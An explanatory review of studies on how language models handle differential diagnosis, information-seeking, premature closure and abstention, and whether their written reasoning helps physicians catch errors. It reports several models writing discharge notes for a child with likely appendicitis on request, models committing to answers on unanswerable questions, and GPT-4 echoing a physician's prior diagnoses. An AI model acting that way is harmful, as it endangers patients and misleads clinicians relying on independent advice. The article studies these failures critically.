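To keep the diagnosis open for the man with chest pain, a model has to list the conditions that could explain his pain, request the ECG and troponin test that would tell them apart, and wait for the results before choosing a diagnosis. A differential-diagnosis prompt instructs the model to list and compare conditions, but this doesn't ensure that the model will seek evidence or wait for it. Researchers have begun to measure these abilities separately.

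### Listing the alternatives

Models are much better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the alternatives early on, as Chai and Zomorrodi found with their teaching cases. Rao and colleagues reported a similar contrast in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. They gave 21 models 29 cases in stages, and the early differentials were inadequate more than 80% of the time, although accuracy on the final diagnosis was high.

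How much a model is penalized for an incomplete differential depends on the scoring rule. Suppose experts expect five conditions and the model lists four of them. The model fails if the list has to be complete, but scores 80% if each condition counts separately.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) found that differentials were the models' weak point, even with partial credit. They tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 invented cases, nearly all of them blood cancers. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, the first days on a ward, and a final work-up with genetic tests. In each round, the model requests information one item at a time and chooses when to stop. It then gives a working diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan, which five copies of GPT-5 Mini score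 against a haematologist's answers.

The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for the differential, which was every model's lowest score. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, scored only 55.2% for the differential, compared with 84.2% for diagnosis.

The scoring was lenient towards long lists. If the haematologist had named five alternatives, for example, only the model's best five counted, and a model lost nothing for extra suggestions until it had made more than ten. The low scores therefore reflect missing conditions rather than too many suggestions. But some of the 23-point gap reflects a harder task, because a full score for the differential requires several matches and a full score for diagnosis requires only one. Specialists also disagree more about alternatives than about the main diagnosis, as Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge.

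The models' written reasoning looked much better than their lists. Seventeen of the models showed full reasoning traces, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded with R-IDEA, a rubric that hospitals use to assess doctors' notes. The traces averaged 8.2 out of 10, and 91% passed the threshold for high-quality reasoning. They earned 89% of the available marks on the part that covers the differential. A differential can evidently do well on the rubric and badly on the benchmark, because the rubric gives marks for a broad list in a sensible order, while the benchmark checks whether the list contains the right conditions.

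The paper is inconsistent about how trace quality relates to accuracy. In the abstract, the two are "decorrelated", but in the results, their correlation across models is 0.56. Models with better traces on average also tended to be more accurate, and trace quality accounts for about 31% (0.56²) of the variation in accuracy between models.

Trace quality and accuracy could be "decorrelated" within a single model even if they rise together across models. Suppose model A's traces average 9 and it is right 70% of the time, while model B's average 7 and it is right 50% of the time. The model with better traces is also more accurate. But if A's traces average 9 both when it is right and when it is wrong, their scores don't help identify which of its answers to trust. Braitsch and colleagues do not report a within-model correlation. They infer a disconnect from high trace scores alongside an average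 accuracy of 56%, but two measures can differ in level and still rise and fall together.

Even the 0.56 may be too high. The grader's comments refer to the reference diagnosis, so it had the right answer and may have given lower scores to traces that missed it. The rubric also assesses how well the reasoning reads, not the faithfulness that Lanham and others tested.

### Asking for the evidence that would decide

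In OncoRounds, models made fewer requests as each case went on, averaging 7.5 in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, even though the last round contained the genetic results that determine treatment.

A model can identify the test it needs and still not order it. In one trace, GPT-OSS 20B had to determine which kind of lymphoma a 32-year-old woman had. It wrote that it needed a genetic test for two rearrangements that would call for more intensive chemotherapy. Without the result, it wrote, "we can assume it's classic DLBCL not double hit", meaning the common form without the rearrangements, and it chose standard chemotherapy. The result was available on request and would have shown both rearrangements. Asking for a differential would not have fixed this error, because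 the model had already considered the right alternative.

Another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia in a 78-year-old man at its first turn, without asking for any more information. Its plan for treating the sepsis was reasonable, but a blood count would have revealed acute leukaemia. A differential might have helped in this case, because the model hadn't considered a blood disease.

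Marking an answer as premature closure can also be too harsh. In a third case, Claude Opus 4.6 misdiagnosed a lymphoma as Kaposi sarcoma, a skin cancer linked to weak immunity. The grader marked this as premature closure, but the model had listed lymphoma as a possibility and recommended a biopsy to confirm its diagnosis. The biopsy would have exposed the mistake, just as an ECG can correct a model that puts too much weight on reflux.

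Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that current models are limited mainly by their failure to seek information, rather than by a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation doesn't establish that, because a better model may both ask for more and interpret it better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 4.3 requests per round and scored 64.8% overall, while GPT-OSS 120B made 5.5 and scored 56.4%. Measuring the share of information obtained also treats all information as equally useful, but for the man with chest pain, one request for an ECG is more useful than ten requests for liver tests.

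Some of the shortfall may come from the test itself. Of the models' requests, 17% were invalid and another 15% were for something that wasn't available until a later round. A doctor told that a bone marrow result isn't ready would ask for it again, but a model may proceed without it.

Braitsch and colleagues found that of 323 attempts in which the first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the last round. They interpret this as anchoring. However, of the 307 attempts that began with the right diagnosis, 156 (50.8%) also ended without a fully right one. Attempts that began without a fully right diagnosis were therefore about 15 percentage points more likely to end without one, and some of that difference must be due to cases that were hard in every round.

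The standard for full marks also rose from round to round. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia, was a complete answer in the first round. By the last round, the model had to identify relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia with particular genetic changes and an adverse risk category. Of the 29 models that were right in the first round, 26 fell short of full marks in the last. Several of these had correctly changed their diagnosis to leukaemia and lost marks for leaving out details, not for sticking with their first answer.

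Anchoring was clearer in other cases. In one, Qwen3 Next 80B attributed a transplant patient's illness to infection in all three rounds and never identified the return of her marrow disease. Models also differed in how often they corrected their initial errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

OncoRounds gave every model the same prompt, so it can't show whether a different prompt would make models ask for more information. The best evidence that a prompt can do this is still Chai and Zomorrodi's finding that MedPrompt improved test choice. The Microsoft panel is weaker evidence because it changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of its wording.

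A model also has to revise its beliefs by the right amount when it gets new evidence. Medical schools assess this with script concordance tests, which describe a patient and a possible diagnosis, add one new finding, and ask whether the diagnosis is now more or less likely. The score depends on agreement with a panel of experienced physicians. For the man with chest pain, the new finding might be a normal first ECG. That should lower the probability of a heart attack considerably but not to zero, and a model could go wrong by ignoring the ECG or by sending him home because of it. Handler and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by McCoy and colleagues as evidence that such tests reveal weaknesses in language models that multiple-choice accuracy does not show.

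### Waiting when more evidence is on its way

Waiting for more evidence is easier to study if the model doesn't have to choose its tests. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of single findings, about 26 per case. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and receives one finding per turn. After each finding, it either waits for the next or gives a final answer.

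For every case, the researchers marked the earliest turn at which the evidence ruled out all the other candidate diagnoses. Three language models had to agree independently on that turn, and five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of 200 cases and accepted 94% of them. An answer before the marked turn counts as early even if it is correct.

The nine models differed widely in how often they answered early. Qwen3-8B did so in 99% of cases and Kimi-K2.5 in 16%. But the models with the lowest rates often had the opposite problem. Kimi-K2.5 reached the end of the evidence without answering in about a third of cases. A low rate of premature closure therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement, because a model can achieve it by rarely committing to a diagnosis.

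The high rates are less surprising because each case gives a model many chances to answer too soon. The evidence became sufficient at turn 21 on average, which leaves about 20 earlier turns. If a model has a 5% chance of answering at each of those turns, it will get through all 20 without answering in 36% of cases (0.95²⁰) and answer early in the other 64%. A patient's conversation with a chatbot has far fewer turns, so it gives the model fewer chances to answer early.

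The result that bears most directly on step-by-step reasoning comes from seven models that Feng and colleagues ran with thinking turned off and on. Five of them are shown here, with accuracy as a share of the cases each model answered:

| Model | Answered early, thinking off | Answered early, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
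| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Thinking made the models commit to a diagnosis much sooner, and their accuracy fell sharply in all but the smallest, which had almost always answered early even without thinking. At least 85% of each model's answers with thinking came more than two turns before the evidence was sufficient.

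This is strong evidence that reasoning does not by itself keep a diagnosis open, because it compares each model with itself. It fits the critics' view that a model asked to reason will generate arguments for whatever diagnosis the evidence so far suggests. The instructions may have contributed, though, because they told the model to answer as soon as it could exclude the other candidates and said it need not wait for every finding. A model that reasons at length about each new finding has more chances to conclude prematurely that it has excluded them. A prompt to list the findings still missing might have had a different effect.

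The experiment also shows how premature closure can be mistaken for anchoring. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the marked turn, 29 to 53% of final outcomes changed, depending on the model. Anchoring on early findings could explain this, but so could stopping early, since a model that stops after five findings will naturally give a different answer if it sees a different five. When both runs in a pair continued until the evidence was sufficient, only 6 to 21% of outcomes changed, excluding Qwen3-8B, which almost never continued that long. Those pairs are a selected group, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the order effect came from stopping early.

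Some of the influence of early evidence persisted. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted a finding near the start that favoured a wrong diagnosis weakly or strongly. After seeing all the original evidence, the models still gave the wrong diagnosis 4 to 13 points more probability in the strong version than in the weak one. Part of this difference may be justified, since a strong finding is real evidence within the case, even though the later findings were meant to rule that diagnosis out.

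### What happens when something makes the model wait

To see how much early answers hurt performance, Feng and colleagues reran every case that a model had answered too soon, blocking any answer before the marked turn. They did not tell the model about the block, and they left its rejected answers out of the conversation. From the marked turn on, the model could answer or keep waiting.

Accuracy on these cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, had answered 371 cases early and got 32.6% of them right. With the block, it got 62.3% right, with unanswered cases counted as wrong. Across the nine models, waiting corrected between 49 and 73% of the wrong early answers and lost a correct answer in 2 to 6% of all the cases it was applied to. The models had enough medical knowledge to solve many of the cases they got wrong, and failed mainly because they answered before seeing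 the evidence.

In the paper, once the model had enough evidence, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 49 to 78% of the cases where its early answer was wrong, a slightly higher range. This figure comes from the model's internal probabilities rather than its answers, and a model may rank the right diagnosis first without giving it as its answer.

No hospital could use this block, because someone would have to know in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. Feng and colleagues therefore built a system that tries to determine when it is sufficient. The system looks up findings that separate easily confused diseases, asks the model which candidates the evidence has distinguished and which it has not, and lets the model propose an answer. A fresh copy of the same model then reviews the proposal. The system submits the answer only if the reviewer accepts it and supports that decision with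 exact quotations from the patient's record.

Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points in five models, but the largest gain, in Claude Opus 4.8, is weak evidence that the review helped. Working alone, that model left 60% of cases unanswered. On a sample of 200 cases, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0% when the researchers only shortened the record of its earlier actions and changed how the software handled its responses. The full system added another 11.5 points. Baselines also differed between experiments. Kimi-K2.6 working alone answered early in 17% of cases in one part of the study and 50% in another.

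A narrower comparison is more informative about differential diagnosis. In one version, the system gave the model reference pages on diseases that matched the case. In the other, it reorganised the same pages by pairs of candidate diagnoses, showing which findings each pair shared and which distinguished them. The second version raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points and reduced wrong early answers in all five models. With 200 cases, that is 8 to 12 more correct answers per model, so the result needs replicating. But it supports the advocates' idea that comparing diseases finding by finding is the useful part of a differential, and the method resembles the exercise that protected Mamede's Brazilian residents.

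Making models wait for more evidence lowered their scores when they already had all the evidence. On a set of such questions, every model did better without the reviewer than with it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.6% without it and 69.8% with it. If the reviewer rejected the proposed diagnosis, the system could not gather more evidence, and an unanswered question counted as wrong.

### Telling a model that it may decline

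A prompt can also directly encourage a model to withhold an answer. Handler and colleagues tested five models with both a standard prompt that allowed abstaining and their own safety prompt. They used MedQA questions with and without the correct option, 861 open-ended health questions from HealthBench, and 191 queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the share of responses in which a model committed to an answer when it should not have.

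| Model | MedQA, standard | MedQA, safety | Open-ended, standard | Open-ended, safety | Provocative, standard | Provocative, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

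On MedQA, the safety prompt cut the false-action rate from about 70% to 48% on average, and it did the same on a set of questions from African medical schools. Four of the models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on the questions that still had a right answer. Grok 3 improved most but also lost accuracy on those questions, which Handler and colleagues describe as a trade-off.

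This is the clearest demonstration that a prompt can reduce premature closure. But the prompt called for abstention and did not mention alternative diagnoses, so the result is not evidence for differential-diagnosis prompting. Even with the safety prompt, the models picked a wrong option on nearly half of the unanswerable questions and complied with most of the provocative queries.

One of the open-ended conversations suggests that a differential can itself contribute to the problem. A patient described recurring hand tremors with no clear cause and gave little other information. Under the standard prompt, Grok 3 wrote a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice before recommending a follow-up visit. Under the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly, put seeing a healthcare provider first and explained when the patient would need emergency care. Its score on the physicians'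 marking scheme rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

The long answer kept several diagnoses open, but it did not reflect that the patient had said too little for a list to be useful. A few questions, such as whether the tremor occurs at rest and what medicines the patient takes, would have narrowed the possibilities more than a longer list could. A differential-diagnosis prompt would probably have added to the list, which the physicians had already marked down.

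Whether that first answer was premature closure depends on the definition. A model that lists possible causes hasn't settled on a diagnosis, though any interim advice it gives commits the patient to a plan. Handler and colleagues use a wider definition, which counts a direct answer to a vague, low-risk question as premature if the model hasn't asked for more information. By that definition, the five models answered 73 to 96% of such questions prematurely with the standard prompt. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt for open-ended questions included instructions to express uncertainty and to recommend immediate care in an emergency, but none to ask the patient questions. That may be one reason the overall improvement was only 4 to 8 points.

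The models did much better when a vague question contained signs of danger, failing on 5 to 36% of these questions. Chest pain in a 58-year-old smoker is such a sign, so the man would have a fair chance of being told to go to hospital. His remark about reflux might lower that chance by making the case sound routine, but these questions were not designed to test that.

A model can also close a case prematurely with the right diagnosis at the top of its list. A provocative query described a five-year-old with fever and three days of sharp pain on the lower right side of the abdomen, which strongly suggested appendicitis, and included an instruction to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. When a model had already named appendicitis,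 asking for a better differential could not have helped, because the mistake was writing the discharge notes despite that diagnosis.

These open-ended results depend on the judgements of GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested. Its judgements matched those of a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, reasonably well, but that model was also tested.

### Overconfidence and answering anyway

A model may answer too soon because it is too sure of its diagnosis, or because it answers even when it is unsure. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes many failures of language models, including premature closure, as miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. Two of its terms help distinguish these causes. Semantic miscalibration means that a model's confidence in a claim doesn't match how often such claims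 are right. Metacognitive miscalibration means that a model misjudges its own competence, and so chooses badly between answering, looking for more information and deferring to someone else.

Comparing reflux with a heart attack might help an overconfident model that puts the man's chance of reflux at 95% instead of 60%, but it would not help one that correctly estimates 60% and still recommends an antacid.

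A model with the right estimate needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose that missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as sending someone for an unnecessary ECG (an invented ratio). The man should then have the ECG whenever

probability of a heart attack × 100 > 1

which means whenever the probability is above 1%. A model could be 90% sure of reflux and still have to send him, as long as a heart attack accounts for more than a tenth of the remainder.

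The experiments show signs of both faults. In Handler and colleagues' study, an instruction to abstain when unsure made four models abstain far more often on unanswerable questions, while they lost only about a point of accuracy on the others. If the models had been equally confident on both kinds of question, the instruction would have changed nothing or reduced right and wrong answers alike. They must therefore have been generally less confident on the unanswerable questions, which they often answered anyway under the standard prompt. The false actions that remained could reflect overconfidence, or a tendency to answer despite low confidence that the prompt was too weak to overcome.

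Feng and colleagues measured confidence separately, using the probabilities that each model assigned to the ten candidate diagnoses. With thinking turned on, the six Qwen models put nearly all their probability on one diagnosis, with an average lead over the runner-up of at least 99 percentage points, and were usually wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered early at about the same rate, in 97% of cases, even though its average lead was only 36 points. The Qwen models' apparent certainty should be read with some caution, because the researchers measured confidence after the model had written its reasoning. If the reasoning had already settled on a diagnosis, near-certainty about the next word would follow almost automatically.

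Confidence was also a poor guide to when a model would answer. The researchers tried to predict whether a waiting model, with thinking turned off, would answer on its next turn. When they compared a moment just before an answer with one just before another wait, a predictor based mainly on how much evidence had arrived correctly identified which was which 83.3% of the time. Adding the model's confidence raised this to only 83.5%. Confidence tends to grow with the evidence, so the two measures overlap, but confidence should have added more if models answered once they became sure enough.

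Hu and colleagues trace part of the problem to how developers evaluate and train models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A model that is 40% sure earns 0.4 points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so answering is always the better strategy, and training on such scores reinforces it. MedQA is usually scored this way, as are most tests used to support claims of medical skill. A test would have to deduct three points for each wrong answer to make abstaining the better choice for any model less than 75% sure.

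## Whether written alternatives and steps help a reader catch errors

A model that answers too soon does less harm if a physician catches its mistakes. Advocates of both kinds of prompt also argue that written alternatives or steps help with this by giving the physician something to check. This claim needs to be tested separately from whether the prompts improve the model's answers. A list of alternatives could remind a physician to rule out a heart attack even if it didn't change the model's answer, and steps that made the model more accurate could also make its remaining mistakes more convincing.

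### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

The most direct test comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, and gave them all the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without a model and the rest to receive one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

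- a bare diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each
- one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation

The researchers gave GPT-4 the same text and scans and left its errors in. The table shows how many percentage points the radiologists' accuracy differed from that of the group without advice, with 95% confidence intervals.

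| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations also did better than those who saw only a diagnosis (by 7.2 points) or a list of alternatives (by 9.7 points). GPT-4 alone outscored every group, including the radiologists who read the explanations, who got fewer than 80% of the cases right.

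The groups differed most when GPT-4 was wrong. The next table shows how often radiologists agreed with the model's diagnosis, or with its first choice if they had a list. Where the table gives a range, one end is for cases with a correct explanation and the other for cases with a flawed one.

| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
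| Five ranked diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91–94% | 30% |

One case shows how a list can mislead. A 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, along with tumours in her liver and spine. The cause was a melanoma that had started in the eye, which GPT-4 diagnosed correctly with the step-by-step prompt. With the list prompt, it put "metastatic carcinoma" first, suggested that the eye mass might have spread from elsewhere, and compared this diagnosis with four other conditions, none of them melanoma.

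### Whether the steps exposed the mistakes

Spitzer and colleagues think that steps let physicians check the model's reasoning against their own knowledge, so that they accept good advice and reject bad advice. They suggest that a list of diagnoses looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of others. They cite research showing that people tend to overlook causes missing from a fault tree, a branching diagram of possible causes. A longer list of branches may make the diagram seem more complete.

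The study's figures give little evidence that steps expose errors. Radiologists shown only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those also shown steps. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a news release about the study, warns that short answers can foster misplaced confidence, but the bare diagnoses did not have that effect here. Flaws in the steps also made little difference. Radiologists followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation was flawed and 91% when it was correct.

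The advantage of steps over a bare diagnosis therefore seems to come mainly from cases where the model was right. Some of the advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with steps and 15 without. If radiologists follow right advice about 90% of the time, one more correct case in 20 could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference in their accuracy. The explanation may also have persuaded more of them to accept a right answer, which is useful but different from catching errors.

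Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of better advice with a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, radiologists shown steps still had about 1.7 times the odds of a right answer compared with those shown only a diagnosis, and 2.8 times compared with those shown a list. The adjustment does not account for how tempting each wrong answer was, and GPT-4 was wrong on five cases when it gave only a diagnosis, seven with a list and four with steps.

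They also repeated the comparison using only the cases where the advice was equally correct or incorrect in all three formats. Accuracy was then 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with a list, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% with no advice, and steps no longer had a significant advantage. The percentages and group sizes are consistent with as few as eight cases. Because accuracy was so high, GPT-4 was probably right on nearly all of them, so this comparison provides little evidence about how readers handle mistakes.

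The harm from lists is harder to dismiss, though an illusion of completeness can't fully explain it. In three of the seven cases where the list began with a wrong diagnosis, the right one was second. If radiologists had always chosen the right diagnosis in those three cases, they could have followed the wrong first choice at most four times in seven, or 57%. They followed it more often than that, so some must have chosen it even when the right diagnosis was listed second.

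The ranking may have anchored physicians. In the melanoma case, GPT-4 labelled its first diagnosis "Best Fit" and explained why each of the others was less likely. A comparison meant to make the model reconsider its first diagnosis can instead give a physician reasons to accept it. Showing other physicians the same five diagnoses in random order would test this.

The numbers for wrong advice also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided, because the researchers counted any diagnosis that matched the model's as following it. The trial scored only the final diagnosis and gave no credit for ordering another test. Prompting such a test is the main benefit a list could have for the man with chest pain.

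### What readers miss in written reasoning

Other experiments are less favourable to written explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text explanations with highlighted areas of an image in a simulated clinical task. Text alone led clinicians to rely too heavily on the AI's advice, but text combined with highlighting could help. Explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice, so that wrong advice came with visibly bad reasons, a warning that readers don't get when a wrong diagnosis is argued fluently.

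In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online participants a model's reasoning about whether behaviour in a scene was morally acceptable, after planting an error in some of the explanations. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an important omission. They also reported an error in 16% of sound explanations, so an omission raised the rate by only about 24 points. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model.

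People who agreed with the model's verdict trusted it more and reported fewer errors. They may have checked less carefully because they agreed, or agreed because they had found nothing wrong. Either way, the result is worrying for a physician who already suspects reflux, because if the model's reasoning leaves out the man's smoking, everything she reads may still be true and support her opinion. She should do better than Park and colleagues' participants, who were not judging medical cases, but only if she compares the explanation with the patient's full message.

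Length makes that comparison harder. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning traces repetitive and poorly organised, and had trouble following them when the model went back to correct itself. To check a step, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew. The explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' trial averaged 189 words, while reasoning models can write thousands, so the trial's results may not apply to full traces.

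Even a careful reader can't find a cause that the model never wrote down, such as the hints in the experiments on unfaithful explanations. Polished reasoning can also accompany a wrong diagnosis, as in the OncoRounds traces.

### A better average with more persuasive errors

An explanation can raise physicians' average accuracy while making a particular wrong answer harder to reject. Their accuracy depends on two kinds of case:

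accuracy = P(model right) × P(physician right | model right) + P(model wrong) × P(physician right | model wrong)

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases (the numbers are invented). Physicians who see only its diagnosis get 85% of those 80 cases right, and they get 40% of the other 20 right by overruling the model. That makes 68 + 8 = 76 correct diagnoses. If the model adds a persuasive explanation, the rates become 95% and 20%, which makes 76 + 4 = 80. Accuracy rises by four percentage points, but physicians now make 16 errors instead of 12 when the model is wrong.

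A hospital deciding whether to adopt step-by-step explanations should consider which errors they cause and which they prevent, as well as the average improvement. If the four new errors are missed heart attacks and the eight avoided ones would have been harmless, patients are worse off. Spitzer and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, so their 12.2-point gain doesn't show whether the explanations are safer.

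### Who gives the first opinion

A physician risks anchoring whether she reads the model's opinion before or after forming her own, but the risk differs. If she reads it first, she may anchor on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

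In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians either to consult a customised GPT-4 from the start or to answer each case with conventional resources first and then consult it. The model listed five diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then set its answers beside the physician's, show where they differed and criticise each diagnosis. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders who did not know the physicians' groups scored their reasoning, diagnosis and next steps.

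In the 2026 journal version, Everett and colleagues report that physicians averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group averaged 75% before consulting the model. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the model went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

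Among physicians who answered first, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the model. No group reconsidered the cases without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering, as it did for Mamede's residents.

The trial didn't compare explanation formats, since both groups had the model's list and critique. Everett and colleagues note that an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, and they credit their collaborative design for the difference. But the physicians in the earlier trial also had less experience with AI, as about 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

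The physician's opinion also influenced the model. When the physician went first, she pasted her answers into the chat along with the case, and the system prompt told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering them. Everett and colleagues later checked 58 consultations, 29 from each group. When the physician went first, the model's independent list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of consultations. When the model went first, they compared its list with the diagnoses of a physician in the other group who had worked on the same case, and the list included all three in only 3% of consultations. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

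This is good evidence that the instruction failed to keep the two opinions independent, but weaker evidence that the model's advice got worse. The sample covered only two of the six cases, the researchers planned the check after seeing the transcripts, and they counted shared diagnoses without separating right ones from wrong ones. A physician's list is also informative, so including her diagnoses is not necessarily a mistake.

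However, a second opinion loses much of its value if it copies the first. Suppose a physician and a model each omit the right diagnosis from their lists in 20% of cases. If their omissions are independent, both omit it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the model copies the physician's list half the time, that rises to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%. The software could prevent this by sending the model only the case and revealing its answer after the physician has recorded hers. Neither could then anchor the other's first opinion, although the physician's account of the case might still favour the diagnosis she suspects.

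### How trainees say they use the lists

Some physicians already use models as a second opinion. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainees in German general practice between March and June 2026. The trainees most often used AI clinically to generate differential diagnoses or look for possible explanations of an unclear case. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Fourteen of the 17 described AI as a source of ideas, and nine used it to check an opinion they had already formed.

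Twelve participants said they compared the model's answers with guidelines or other standard references. But nine recognised that its answers could create a false sense of security, and three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so. Four worried that its suggestions could lead to unnecessary tests.

These are the trainees' own accounts, and the researchers did not observe them with patients. People may want to appear careful in an interview, and they can't report an influence they haven't noticed. The interviews show how some trainees think they use differential lists, but not how often the lists correct or mislead them.

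GPT-4 tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses when checking an opinion the physician had already formed. One trainee warned that a suggestive question gets a confirming answer whether or not the idea is right. If a trainee enters the chest-pain case with the note "probably reflux" and the model puts reflux first, she can't tell whether it reached that conclusion independently or followed her suggestion.
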